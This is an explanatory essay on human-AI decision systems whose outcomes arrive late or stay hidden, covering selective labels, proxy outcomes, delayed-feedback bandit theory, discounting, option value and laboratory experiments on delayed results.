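# Designing human-AI decision systems when results are slow or hidden

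## Why some decisions give too little feedback to learn from

A human-AI decision system consists of people, an AI tool and the rules for how they make a decision together. In a bank, a credit model estimates how likely an applicant is to default, a loan officer reads the estimate alongside the application, and the bank's rules set when the officer may overrule the model. A coastal town might similarly combine an engineer, a flood model and a planning code.

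*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys over 100 papers on experiments with human-AI decision systems, with tasks including loan approval, stock prices, bail and chess. Many of these tasks use historical data, such as old loans from the company Lending Club, so the experimenter already knows the answer when the participant decides. Outside the laboratory, the answer may take decades to arrive. The final outcome is the late result that people want the decision to improve, such as retirement wealth or flood damage. The feedback delay is the time between the decision and when anyone can observe that outcome.

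### The learning loop and how it breaks

People normally get better at decisions by observing the results and adjusting. In a human-AI decision system, the person, the AI model and the organisation all adjust this way, at different speeds. In lending, for example, the loan officer revises her sense of which applicants are risky, and developers retrain the model on newer records. The organisation changes the cutoff score or the officer's freedom to overrule the model, and decides whether to keep using the model at all. Since all three learn from the same outcomes, a gap in those outcomes misleads them all in the same direction, so agreement between the officer and the model is weak evidence that either is right.

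Delay is the simplest reason a decision gives too little feedback. A lender that grants 1,000 three-year loans a month and retrains its credit model every quarter will have granted 36,000 loans and retrained the model 12 times by the time the first month's loans have run their full term. At that point it has complete results for only that first monthly cohort. If it waits for a full year of completed cohorts before it trusts a pattern, it will have granted 47,000 loans. It gets some information sooner, because some borrowers miss payments within months. But the later loans that have already closed are an unrepresentative sample, made up of people who defaulted early and people who repaid early. In climate decisions, the people who made the choice may have retired before the result is known. A town that raises its sea wall for the sea level of 2070 finds out around 2070 whether it chose the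 right height.

A lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, however long it waits. This is the problem of selective labels, in which a decision-maker records outcomes only for the cases it selects. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains how this affects testing a model. The lender would like to know the model's average squared error over everyone who applies, E[(Y − μ(X))²], where Y is the outcome and μ(X) is the model's prediction from an applicant's features X. Its records yield only E[(Y − μ(X))² | Z = 1], the error among applicants it accepted, where Z = 1 marks an accepted application. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists financial auditing, urban planning and wildlife conservation among the fields where researchers have met the problem. A climate example would be an agency that sends damage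 surveyors only to districts that its flood model marks as high-risk. If the model wrongly marks a district as low-risk, the agency has no survey from there to correct it.

Retraining can make this worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with a small example, which can be restated in terms of lending. Suppose every applicant would repay, and nine in ten belong to group A and the rest to group B. The model has one adjustable number, a slope between zero and some maximum. A slope of zero accepts everyone and best fits the whole population, while any slope above zero accepts only group B. If the lender starts slightly above zero, it sees only group B, all of whom repay, and the maximum slope fits those records best. One round of retraining therefore moves the lender from a nearly correct model to the one furthest from correct,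 even though its records show a perfect repayment rate and the applicants haven't changed their behaviour. The example is a worst case, with a model too crude to express "everyone repays", and it can't be used to estimate how far real lenders drift. But it does show that retraining on fresh data is not guaranteed to correct a model eventually.

D’Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that evaluators face the same problem, because their test data come from the decision system they hope to improve. One partial remedy, used in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), relies on the fact that one officer refuses people whom another would have accepted. However, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) warn in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections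 for skewed samples often fail in this setting.

Noise can make outcomes hard to learn from even when they all arrive on time. If a stock picker beats the market by an average of 2 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points, it would take about 100 years of results for her average lead to be two standard errors above zero. Similarly, a town may not know whether its levee has a 1% or a 2% chance of being breached each year. The chance of ten years without a breach is about 90% with the better levee and 82% with the worse one, so a decade without a breach is only weak evidence that the town has the better levee.

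Feedback is also hard to learn from when an outcome has many causes. If a borrower defaults after a plant closure, a divorce and a rise in interest rates, the loan officer could draw almost any lesson from it. If flood damage falls in the ten years after a town builds a levee, but rainfall was also low and several families left the lowest streets, the town can't easily tell how much the levee helped. The decision itself is also one of the causes, and this can distort training data. *Under-reliance or misalignment?* (Guerdan, Holstein and Wu, 2022) gives an example from child welfare. A social worker opens an investigation into a high-risk family, the help that follows averts abuse, and the file then shows a high-risk family with a good result. A model trained on such files will underestimate the risk in the cases that the intervention helped most. A bank's credit model would make the same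 error if the bank offered payment holidays to its riskiest borrowers.

Sometimes the outcome of a decision is clear, but it falls on someone other than the people who made the decision. A mortgage broker collects a commission at signing, and the borrower bears the loss if the payments turn out to be too high. A levee that protects one town can flood the next town downstream, where the damage comes out of a different budget. This can go on for years even if nobody in the deciding organisation is careless.

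The last break occurs when the model predicts a different outcome from the one that matters. This is easy to overlook because the data look complete. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of lenders using loan default as a proxy (an early measure that people use in place of the final outcome) for creditworthiness, even though a natural disaster can push a responsible borrower into default. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a screening tool for child welfare calls predicts placement in foster care within two years, while the social workers who use it want to know whether a child is in danger now. A flood model built on insurance claims would have the same fault, because a street where few households can afford insurance would produce few claims and look safe.

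This mismatch also undermines the usual way of evaluating the human. Researchers commonly count it as "under-reliance" when a person overrules a model whose prediction later proves correct. But if the model predicted a proxy, the person may have been right about the outcome that mattered. Guerdan and colleagues worry that organisations will then press staff to follow a misaligned tool. Their paper is a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how often this happens. A person who overrules a bad proxy may also be wrong about the intended outcome, and nobody can tell without some measure of that outcome.

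### Kind and wicked environments

Psychologists had terms for these failures before AI tools became common. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of an early twentieth-century New York physician famous for spotting typhoid before other doctors could. He felt patients' tongues, one after another, and predicted who would develop the disease. His predictions always came true because his hands were spreading it, so fast and plentiful feedback kept confirming his apparent skill.

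Hogarth and colleagues separate the setting where a person learns from the target setting where the person applies the lesson. An environment is kind when the information in the two settings matches closely, and wicked when there is a systematic mismatch. They work through six cases with a manager who hires on a test score:

- The test predicts job performance perfectly (kind).
- The test predicts performance with random error (kind).
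- The manager never sees how low scorers would have performed, because they weren't hired (wicked).
- The pool of applicants has changed without the manager noticing (wicked).
- The people hired get special treatment, such as excellent mentors, which inflates their performance (wicked).
- The manager judges by something unrelated to performance, such as looks (wicked).

The manager's missing low scorers are an example of selective labels, and the payment holidays have the same effect as the excellent mentors. Delay does harm through these other problems rather than as a separate case, because a lender with three-year-old results is learning from a pool of applicants that may no longer exist.

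A learning environment with only random error still counts as kind, because random error weakens a lesson without biasing it, whereas a systematic mismatch can persist however much data is collected. This distinction is useful to a lender with thousands of loans, but it makes little practical difference to a town with one levee, which would have to wait centuries for more data.

Mutual fund companies drop their worst funds, so an investor who studies only the surviving funds will overestimate past returns. In the "hot stove" effect, a bad early experience stops people from trying again, so they never discover that it was unrepresentative. For example, managers may abandon a new process because its first effects were bad. An organisation could easily discard an AI tool in the same way if the tool takes effort now and brings benefits in five years.

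The question of when to trust an expert's intuition has a similar answer. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgment, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. Although they came from opposing research traditions, they agreed on two conditions in their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. First, the environment must have high validity, meaning stable relationships between cues that a person can identify and the events that follow. Second, the person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those relationships through long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback.

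A neonatal nurse judging whether an infant has an infection meets both conditions. A stock picker fails on validity, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already be reflected in the price. Finance professionals making long-term judgments fail on feedback, which the paper calls "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". The same professionals may get ample feedback on short-term tasks, and Kahneman in particular suspected that the confidence they gain from those tasks carries over to long-term judgments where they have little skill. Neither author thought that an expert's feeling of certainty reliably indicated whether the conditions were met.

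An algorithm applies weak cues more consistently than a person does, but it needs outcomes to find those cues, so it can't always take over where intuition fails. Kahneman and Klein cite a meta-analysis of 136 studies, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine, in which algorithms beat human judges in 63, tied in 65 and lost in 8. They recommend algorithms for personal loans and call the result an unequivocal improvement. But their own conditions for building an algorithm include a reliable and measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and a low chance that changing conditions will make it obsolete. A consumer lender has many similar cases but has outcomes only for the people it accepted, so their verdict on loans seems a little too confident. The town with the sea wall has few similar cases, and the changing climate that led it to build the wall could also make an algorithm obsolete.

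### What would make a decision bad

All of this assumes that people know what they are trying to achieve, but often nobody has written the goal down. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that a researcher can't call someone's decision flawed unless that person had enough information, in principle, to work out the best one. The person needs to know the available actions, the possible states of the world, how the information on display relates to those states, and the scoring rule, which assigns a number to every combination of action and state.

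One example is a traveller deciding whether to book a flight that may be delayed. Booking scores 0.5 if the flight is on time and −1 if it is late. Not booking scores −0.5 if the flight is on time and 0.8 if it is late. If the probability of delay is p, booking has an expected score of 0.5 − 1.5p and not booking has −0.5 + 1.3p, so the traveller should book whenever p is below about 36%. At p = 30%, booking is the right decision even if the flight turns out to be late. A different scoring rule would move the threshold and could make not booking the right decision at the same p.

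Hullman and colleagues applied this test to 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from the pool Lai and colleagues surveyed. Researchers drew conclusions about flaws in human decisions in 39 of them, but gave participants a well-defined problem in at least one condition in only 10 of those 39. The other studies can still be useful, because a randomised experiment can show that an AI tool raised accuracy even if it can't show that people without the tool were biased.

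The standard is for controlled experiments, where the researcher can look up the truth. I think slow decisions also need somebody to state whose outcome counts, over what period, and how to weigh a gain now against a loss later. Suppose an adviser moves a nervous client from shares into cash just before a crash, and the client never moves back. The advice looks excellent on next year's statement but may have been terrible for the client's wealth at retirement. More data won't settle whether it was good advice until someone chooses how to measure it. Scoring a decision by its expected result lets us judge it before the outcome arrives, but only if the probabilities can be trusted, and checking them requires outcomes.

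### Late outcomes and outcomes that nobody will see

A bank that makes a three-year loan can wait to see whether it is repaid, but it will never learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Accepted cases also leave some outcomes permanently hidden because, as *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out, the outcome appears under only one of the possible decisions. If a borrower repays a loan at 9% interest, the bank never sees what would have happened with the same loan at 6%. Similarly, a town can count the flood damage after building a wall, but not the damage that the same storms would have done without it.

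Some outcomes are missing only because nobody collects them, like the losses of uninsured households, and a survey would fix that. For the rest, a decision-maker can sometimes turn a hidden outcome into a delayed one. If a lender approves a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse, it will eventually see whether they repay, though some of the loans will go bad. It still won't know whether any particular refused applicant would have repaid, but it can estimate the average for the group. A town with a single sea wall can't experiment this way, so it has to rely on comparisons with other towns or on simulated storms.

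## What formal models say about late feedback

A decision-maker who eventually sees every outcome can still go wrong by judging too early. The simplest case is a sign reversal, an effect that is good in the short run and bad in the long run, or the other way round. Suppose a lender adopts an AI tool that approves loans with fewer staff. The tool saves $10,000 a month from the start, but after month 24 it also loses $15,000 a month through bad loans. A 12-month pilot shows a gain of $120,000. The running total peaks at $240,000 at month 24, then falls by $5,000 a month, reaching zero at month 72 and becoming a growing loss after that.

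The running total gives poor warning of the losses. At month 60 it is still +$60,000, although the lender has lost money every month for three years. The lender would do better to watch the monthly result, which turns negative in month 25. But if monthly results have a standard deviation of $30,000, the lender would need about 16 months of results under the new pattern before their average was two standard errors below the old level.

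Whether switching off the tool stops the losses depends on what causes them. If fraudsters have learned to fool the tool, the losses end when the lender stops using it, and a lender that quits at month 24 keeps its $240,000. If each month's approvals instead go bad 24 months later, quitting at month 24 leaves $360,000 of losses still to come, and the lender loses $120,000 overall. Even the 12-month pilot loses $60,000 overall once its loans go bad. The accounts for the first 24 months are identical in both cases.

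A bigger pilot that ran the tool in 100 branches for 12 months would measure the early gain more precisely, but it wouldn't show what happens in month 25. The example depends on the assumption that the harm begins after the evaluation ends, which the evaluation can't check.

### What delay costs a learning algorithm

The standard model of learning by trial is the multi-armed bandit. In each round, a learner picks one of K options and sees only that option's result. The learner's regret is its total shortfall compared with picking the best option every time. For a lender, a round could be a loan and the options could be loan products.

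Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, showed that the cost of delay depends on how stable the world is. In a stochastic problem, each option's results come from a distribution that never changes. Delay then adds a fixed amount to the regret:

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σ Δᵢ Gᵢ

Here Δᵢ is how much worse option i is, on average, than the best option, and Gᵢ is the largest number of results for option i expected to be outstanding at once. The proof uses a separate queue to store each option's incoming results. Because any result for an option is as informative as any other, an ordinary algorithm can learn from the queues as if there were no delay.

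The lender described earlier makes 1,000 new three-year loans a month, so it is waiting for at most 36,000 results at any time. If the worse of two products earns $50 less per loan, delay adds at most $1.8 million to the lender's regret, whether the lender stays in business for 10 years or 50.

In an adversarial problem, the results can follow any sequence, so old results may not help predict current ones. Joulani and colleagues handle this by running several copies of the learner, each of which waits for its own last result before acting again. A delay of d rounds requires d + 1 copies, and each copy learns from only a small share of the rounds. If regret without delay grows in proportion to √T over T rounds, regret with delay grows in proportion to √((d + 1)T). A delay of 24 rounds therefore multiplies regret by five.

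The 2013 paper could not show that this extra regret was unavoidable in bandit problems, and its bound turned out to be too pessimistic. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) lists the best known adversarial regret rate as √(KT) + √D, where D is the sum of all the delays. With ten options and a delay of 24 rounds, that is about 8.1√T, compared with 15.8√T under the older bound and 3.2√T with no delay (ignoring constants and logarithms). The extra regret from delay still grows the longer an adversarial problem runs.

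The loss caused by delay also depends on the algorithm. Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*, studied a popular method that always picks the option that currently looks most promising. With K options and a delay of d rounds, it can spend about d rounds on one bad option before the results arrive, then do the same with the next, for a total loss proportional to Kd. A method that spreads its trials evenly over the options it has not ruled out has a loss proportional to d. An organisation that puts everything behind its current favourite while it waits for results makes the first method's mistake.

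These guarantees are reassuring only when decisions continue for much longer than the delay. A consumer lender might meet that condition, but a town that chooses one sea wall every 50 years doesn't, because its first result arrives when the next wall is due. Caution also sacrifices more performance when delays are long. *Prudent-Banker* (2026) proves that, for learners that must perform nearly as well as a safe baseline, long delays force the same trade-off between safety and performance as deciding in large batches.

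The 2013 results also assume that the delay is unrelated to the outcome. This assumption often fails. Lancewicki and colleagues cite clinical trials, where some side effects take longer to surface than others. Early results can then make a worse option look better. Suppose 10% of borrowers default on product A, all in the first year, while 20% default on product B, all in the third year because its early payments are low. After 12 months, the lender sees defaults only on product A and moves its customers to product B.

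The remedy is to allow for the worst about results that haven't arrived. Lancewicki and colleagues do this by widening their error margins, and the extra loss depends on how long it takes for almost all results to come in. For example, if the best option beats the next best by 4 percentage points, the relevant wait is the time by which 99% of results have arrived. *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* (Han, 2026) shows that a learner can manage without any results from the best option, as long as enough arrive from the others. This is possible because, if every missing result is counted as a success, the best option never looks worse than it is, and each inferior option looks worse than the best once most of its results are in.

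A credit model learns about one applicant from the records of others who share features such as income and age. Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour (2026) prove in *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* that learning this way does not increase the loss in performance from delay when delay is unrelated to the outcome. When delay depends on the outcome, that loss grows with the square root of the number of features, so 100 features can make it ten times as large.

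### Why more computing power doesn't bring the outcome forward

None of these formulas includes computing power. Researchers also prove lower bounds that hold however much a learner computes. Gaikwad (2026), in *Delay Complexity Dimension*, gives one for a classifier that sees only the labels that arrive within a fixed window. If lateness is unrelated to the outcome and a quarter of labels arrive in time, the classifier needs about four times as many cases as it would if all labels did. It needs fewer if a missing label is informative. For example, if every bad loan defaulted within the window, any loan still unlabeled at the end would be good, and the lender would lose no information by not waiting longer. But to use missing labels this way, the lender must already know how often unlabeled loans turn out well, which it can learn only from loans that have run their full term.

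Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss the same constraint on AI development. Developers have to wait for data from real use, and people may be reluctant to be test subjects while a system still has faults. *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that greater intelligence could learn more from each experiment and run more of them in parallel, but accepts that the slowest step still limits the overall speed. In its example, a three-hour shopping trip includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast cuts the trip to 72 minutes, but no car can cut it below the hour spent shopping. Similarly, if a lender needs 36 months for its loans to finish and one month to analyse them, unlimited computing power saves it one month.

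Computing power can help a decision-maker use early signals, such as a missed payment, more effectively. In *Delayed Bandits*, Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023) worked out when such signals reduce regret. In their model, choosing one of K options leads at once to one of S visible states, and that state leads to a loss d rounds later. Over T rounds, regret grows as √((K + min(S, d))T) if the link from state to loss is stable, but as √((K + d)T) if the link can change arbitrarily, the same as with no early signals. With 10 options, 5 states and a delay of 100 rounds, a stable link cuts the regret from about 10.5√T to 3.9√T.

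Early signals are therefore useful here because their link to late outcomes is stable, and only those outcomes can confirm that it is. The model also assumes that the action affects the loss only through the visible state. This rules out the surrogate paradox, in which an action improves an early measure but worsens the final outcome. A missed-payment signal would violate this assumption if the AI tool also changed the timing of missed payments, for instance by steering borrowers into loans with low early instalments.

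### How much a late harm counts

Even a decision-maker that knows exactly what harm will arrive and when has to decide how much that harm should count today. The usual method divides a harm H that arrives in t years by (1 + r)ᵗ, where r is the annual discount rate. A harm of 1,000 in 50 years counts as about 372 today at a rate of 2%, and about 34 at 7%. A project that brings a benefit of 100 now and causes that harm would fail a cost-benefit test at 2% and easily pass at 7%.

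The discount rate matters most for decisions whose outcomes are hardest to observe. It hardly matters for the lender's AI tool. If the tool runs forever, its gains outweigh its losses only if (1 + r)² is more than 1.5, which requires a discount rate r above 22%. But if the monthly loss of $15,000 started after 50 years instead of two, any rate above about 0.8% would make the tool look worthwhile.

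Economists often build the discount rate from three numbers, using a formula that goes back to Frank Ramsey: r = ρ + ηg. Here ρ is how much less a benefit counts simply because it comes later, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people become richer. Ramsey thought ρ should be zero, because a person's welfare matters equally whenever they live. In his 2006 review of climate economics for the British government, Nicholas Stern set ρ at 0.1%, only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out, and arrived at a rate of about 1.4%. On this view, a later harm should count for less mainly because its victims will probably be richer, so the case for discounting weakens if they will be poor.

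William Nordhaus argued that the discount rate should match actual returns on investments, and used about 5.5%. A harm of 1,000 in 50 years counts as about 500 today at Stern's rate and about 69 at Nordhaus's. Nordhaus reasoned that a society that accepts low returns on flood defences gives up better investments elsewhere, and could leave its descendants worse off. At 7%, for example, 34 invested today would grow to 1,000 in 50 years and could compensate the victims in full. This argument is strong when somebody sets the money aside for the victims, but usually nobody does, and they bear the harm while others keep the returns.

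US government guidance has moved between these positions. In 2003 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to use rates of 3% and 7%, and in 2023 it replaced them with 2%. According to OMB's *Circular A-4 Appendix* (2023), this is the average inflation-adjusted yield on government debt over 30 years, 1.7%, plus 0.3 points for a different measure of inflation. The American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* called the method defensible but objected that, given the recent rise in inflation, the rate might not match conditions for regulated businesses. *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, by the environmental advocacy group EDGI, defended 2% as fairer to future generations and claimed wide support for it among economists and philosophers. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, OMB withdrew the 2023 guidance in February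 2025 and restored the 2003 version.

The 2023 guidance also lowered the rate for distant effects, to 1.1% for those after 2163, according to a summary on the American Economic Association's website. One argument for a falling rate starts from uncertainty about the right rate. If 2% and 7% are equally likely, a harm of 1,000 in 50 years has an average present value of about 203, equivalent to a single rate of 3.2%. Over 100 years the equivalent rate falls to 2.7%, because the 7% case adds almost nothing to the average.

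### When it pays to wait

Discounting treats the decision as one made now, but a decision-maker can sometimes wait and learn more first. Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until then. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in a separate paper the same year, developed the idea for irreversible decisions.

Suppose a town could drain a marsh and build houses on it. Building now gains 10 immediately and can't be undone. Later, the project brings either a further gain of 20 or, if the marsh turns out to have protected the town from floods, a loss of 30. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the expected value of building now is 10 + ½(20) + ½(−30) = 5. This is positive, so the project passes a simple cost-benefit test.

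If the town waits, it gives up the immediate 10 but learns which outcome is coming. It then builds only in the good case, so waiting is worth ½(20) + ½(0) = 10. Waiting is therefore better than building now, even though the town is risk-neutral. If waiting brings no information, building later has an expected loss of 5, so the town never builds. Waiting is then worth nothing, and building now is better.

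In this example, waiting is worth 10 with the information and 0 without it, so keeping the choice open is worth 10. The information improves the whole decision by only 5, because without it the town would have built at once, for an expected value of 5. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) separates these two easily confused quantities.

The OECD lists uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn as the conditions for this kind of option value. Changing the example shows why the last two matter. If the town could remove the houses at no cost before the −30 arrived, building now would be worth 10 + ½(20) = 20, so it should build now. If the houses can't be removed and waiting reveals the answer only with probability q, waiting is worth 10q, which beats building now only when q is above one half. That is hard to achieve when results are slow, because a one-year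 pause to study an effect that takes 20 years to appear may teach the town very little.

Irreversibility can also favour acting. If the town delays a flood defence and the sea destroys a neighbourhood, nobody can undo the loss. When building and waiting can each permanently rule out some options, the town has to compare the two, and waiting has no automatic advantage.

Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whatever the decision-maker did. But people learn about many AI tools mostly by using them, just as the town would learn how the marsh behaves only by building on it. Suppose the town could learn this by building on a tenth of the marsh. The first tenth has an expected value of 0.5, and building on the rest only in the good case adds 9, for a total of 9.5. That is much better than building on the whole marsh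 now, which is the basic argument for a staged rollout. But the first stage must last long enough for the answer to appear. A 12-month pilot of the lender's AI tool would have led to approval a year before the trouble started.

### How AI help can change what people learn

In all the models so far, an extra option can't hurt a well-informed decision-maker, who can ignore it. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) shows how an extra option can hurt when resisting temptation takes effort. In the model, a junior researcher has either low or high skill. Each period she chooses between a short project, which yields 1 immediately if it succeeds, and a long project, which yields more but only in the next period. The discounted value of that later reward is G, which is greater than 1.

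A skilled researcher always succeeds. An unskilled one succeeds with probability p_N on her own and with a higher probability p_A if she uses AI. She can become skilled by the next period only if she works on her own.

The model represents temptation as a penalty of α(τ − r)², where τ is the largest immediate payoff she could expect from any option, r is the immediate payoff from the option she chooses, and α measures how hard she finds self-control. If she chooses the long project, r is 0 and the penalty is ατ². AI makes quick success more likely, which raises τ from p_N to p_A and increases the penalty for choosing the long project, even if she never uses AI.

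To put numbers on this, let p_N = 0.5, p_A = 0.8, G = 1.9 and α = 1. The unskilled researcher's payoffs for a single period are then:

| Choice | AI unavailable | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Short project, alone | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Long project, alone | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Short project, with AI | – | 0.80 |
| Long project, with AI | – | 0.88 |

Without AI she prefers the long project, worth 0.5 × 1.9 − 0.5² = 0.70. When AI becomes available, the same work is worth 0.95 − 0.8² = 0.31, and the short project alone is now better at 0.41. Once skilled, she earns 1 per period. What she does next depends on her patience, measured by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, where a higher number means more weight on the future. Holding G fixed, there are three cases:

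- If δ is below 0.6, she uses AI for the long project and never becomes skilled, but she is better off than without AI because she cares mostly about the present.
- If δ is between 0.6 and about 0.8, she also uses AI and stays unskilled, but she would have been better off if it had never existed.
- If δ is above about 0.8, she works alone and becomes skilled. She is still worse off, because the temptation has made her first period of work harder.

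In the last case she also switches from the long project to the short one without using the AI. Fudenberg and Levine call this "reversal". An employer could easily miss it, because the switch would not appear in records of AI use.

"Blowing off" is when a researcher gives the long project to AI and stops learning. A researcher with a more severe self-control problem can suffer "discouragement", where she abandons the long project and uses AI for the short one. In the example with α = 1.5, discouragement occurs when δ is below about 0.69.

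AI can also lead people to acquire more skill. Skill has a drawback in this model because a skilled researcher is certain to succeed at the short project, which makes it more tempting. Let G = 4 and α = 3.6, with the same chances of success. Without AI, an unskilled researcher gets 1.10 per period from long projects. If she became skilled, long projects would be worth only 4 − 3.6 = 0.4, so she would choose short ones and get 1. She therefore prefers to stay unskilled. With AI, the most she can get while unskilled falls to about 0.90, and she becomes skilled if she is patient enough. With δ = 0.95, her overall welfare falls from 1.10 to about 0.96, but an evaluation that measured only skill would show only the gain in skill.

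These results depend on different assumptions. An unused AI tool lowers welfare only if its mere availability makes other work harder to stick to. The reversal also requires the cost of self-control to rise faster than the temptation, as it does with the square in the formula. If the cost rose linearly, AI would make both kinds of unaided work less attractive by the same amount, leaving their order unchanged. The loss of skill requires that people learn by doing the work themselves. Patience doesn't always prevent this loss. In a more general version of the model, a patient researcher may keep using AI if skills decay quickly, because she would often be back in the unskilled state.

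Fudenberg and Levine prove what could happen but don't estimate how strong temptation is in real workplaces, so their model can't show which of these cases is common. Trials that measure loss of skill can test part of the model, but the effort of self-control is much harder to observe. The model also treats all AI help as the same. Fudenberg and Levine acknowledge this limit and cite evidence that a well-structured AI tutor can improve exam performance.

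## Laboratory experiments on delayed results, with and without AI advice

The models so far mostly describe learners who handle delay optimally. Laboratory experiments show how real people handle it, usually by simulating weeks or decades in about an hour. In several of these experiments, people do badly without any AI tool, so a human-AI decision system that handles delay poorly may have had the problem before it included AI.

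### People on their own

In the beer distribution game, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week, each player orders beer from the next supplier up the chain. An order takes about two weeks to reach the supplier, and the beer takes another two weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and each case a player owes but can't deliver costs $1. Customers buy four cases a week until week five, and eight from then on.

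That single change is enough to throw most teams into chaos. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989), John Sterman analysed 11 games and found an average team cost of $2,028, about ten times the $204 that a simple ordering rule could have achieved. He found that players' orders roughly followed this formula:

order = expected demand + α × (target stock − current stock − β × beer already on order)

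Here α is how quickly the player tries to close a shortage, and β is the share of the beer already on order that the player takes into account. A player who counts all of it has a β of 1, but the average was about 0.34. Suppose a retailer is 12 cases short, ignores what is on order, and has to wait four weeks for deliveries. If she orders 12 extra cases a week until the first ones arrive, she orders 48 in total, which is 36 too many. A lender could make the same mistake by tightening its cutoff score every month because loans it has already made keep defaulting.

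Most players blamed the customers. When Sterman asked them afterwards to sketch customer demand, they tended to draw large swings, although demand had changed only once.

Croson, Donohue and colleagues (2014), in *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, kept customer demand constant and told every player so, but orders still swung. Their explanation is that players hold extra stock because they don't trust the others to order sensibly, which is a reasonable worry in this game. But distrust can't fully explain the problem, because people also struggle when they play alone. Diehl and Sterman (1995), in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, gave individuals a simulated inventory to manage and varied the delay. The longer the delay, the further people fell below the performance they could have achieved.

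Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993) studied a different problem in *Utility Maximization and Melioration*. Their participants chose repeatedly between two options, one of which always paid more at that moment but lowered the later pay from both. In a version with round numbers, option A pays 7 − 5x cents and option B pays 5 − 5x cents, where x is the share of the person's last ten choices that went to A. A always pays 2 cents more than B, but each choice of A also takes half a cent off each of the next ten payments, a total of 5 cents. After ten choices, someone who always picks A earns 2 cents per choice, and someone who always picks B earns 5.

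Many participants drifted towards the option with the larger immediate reward, a pattern called melioration. They had to discover the later loss for themselves, unlike the researcher in Fudenberg and Levine's model, who knows that using AI will keep her unskilled. Telling people how well they could be doing may not prevent this pattern. In *Melioration Dominates Maximization*, Neth, Sims and Gray (2006) gave participants that information during a similar task with random rewards, and 19 of 22 still favoured the immediate gain.

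This may not be irrational. In *Melioration as Rational Choice* (2013), Sims, Neth and colleagues calculated what an unbiased learner would conclude from the evidence participants saw. That learner would also have chosen the immediate gain, because the evidence for the later loss was too weak. By the standard of Hullman and colleagues, the participants' choices therefore can't count as flawed. The result also suggests that describing the task better would help more than urging people to be patient.

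### Can people reason about slow accumulation at all?

The carbon bathtub task gives participants the information they need, so they don't have to learn from experience. In *Understanding Public Complacency about Climate Change*, Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007) gave 212 graduate students at MIT a short description of how carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere. Some then saw a scenario in which the carbon dioxide concentration rises to 400 parts per million and levels off by 2100, and had to sketch the emissions and natural removal that would produce this path.

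The atmosphere works like a bathtub, where the water level stops rising only when inflow equals outflow. Emissions at the time were about twice natural removal, so to stabilise the concentration, either emissions had to fall a long way or removal had to rise. Yet 84% of the students drew patterns that broke this rule, and nearly two-thirds thought concentrations could stabilise while emissions stayed above removal. Many drew emissions rising and levelling off just as the concentration did. Someone who believes concentrations follow emissions this closely will also think it is safe to wait for visible damage before cutting emissions.

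Researchers disagree about whether the wording and graphs of these tasks cause the errors. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2009) argue in *Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?* that they don't. They used an easier problem about people entering and leaving a shop, and participants still made the errors after changes to the display, the setting and their motivation. But Fischer, Degen and Funke (2015) found in *Improving Stock-Flow Reasoning with Verbal Formats* that people did better when they got such problems in words instead of graphs.

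*Managing the Budget* (Newell, Kary and colleagues, 2016) shows why better scores don't always mean better understanding. Participants did better when the carbon problem was recast as one about controlling debt, but a second experiment, about savings, suggested that the debt version had only happened to push people towards the right answer. I think the evidence shows that wording affects how many people get the answer right, but enough people still get it wrong that it is risky to assume decision-makers understand accumulation. Designers of AI tools for such decisions should therefore test users on a new problem, because users may have learned only to copy the display.

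### Blaming the wrong adviser

AI advice adds possible causes for a bad result. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied this with 26 video game players who each commanded a fleet in six short naval battles. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, the player decided how many of five aircraft would defend the fleet's carrier and how many would attack the enemy's. One AI agent gave advice on defence and another on attack.

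The timing of the defence mattered most. Players scored best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence agent advised sending them immediately and in a batch. After a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even when their defensive strategy stayed the same. They were much less likely to switch after a good game (p = 0.002). Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong decision, and therefore the wrong agent.

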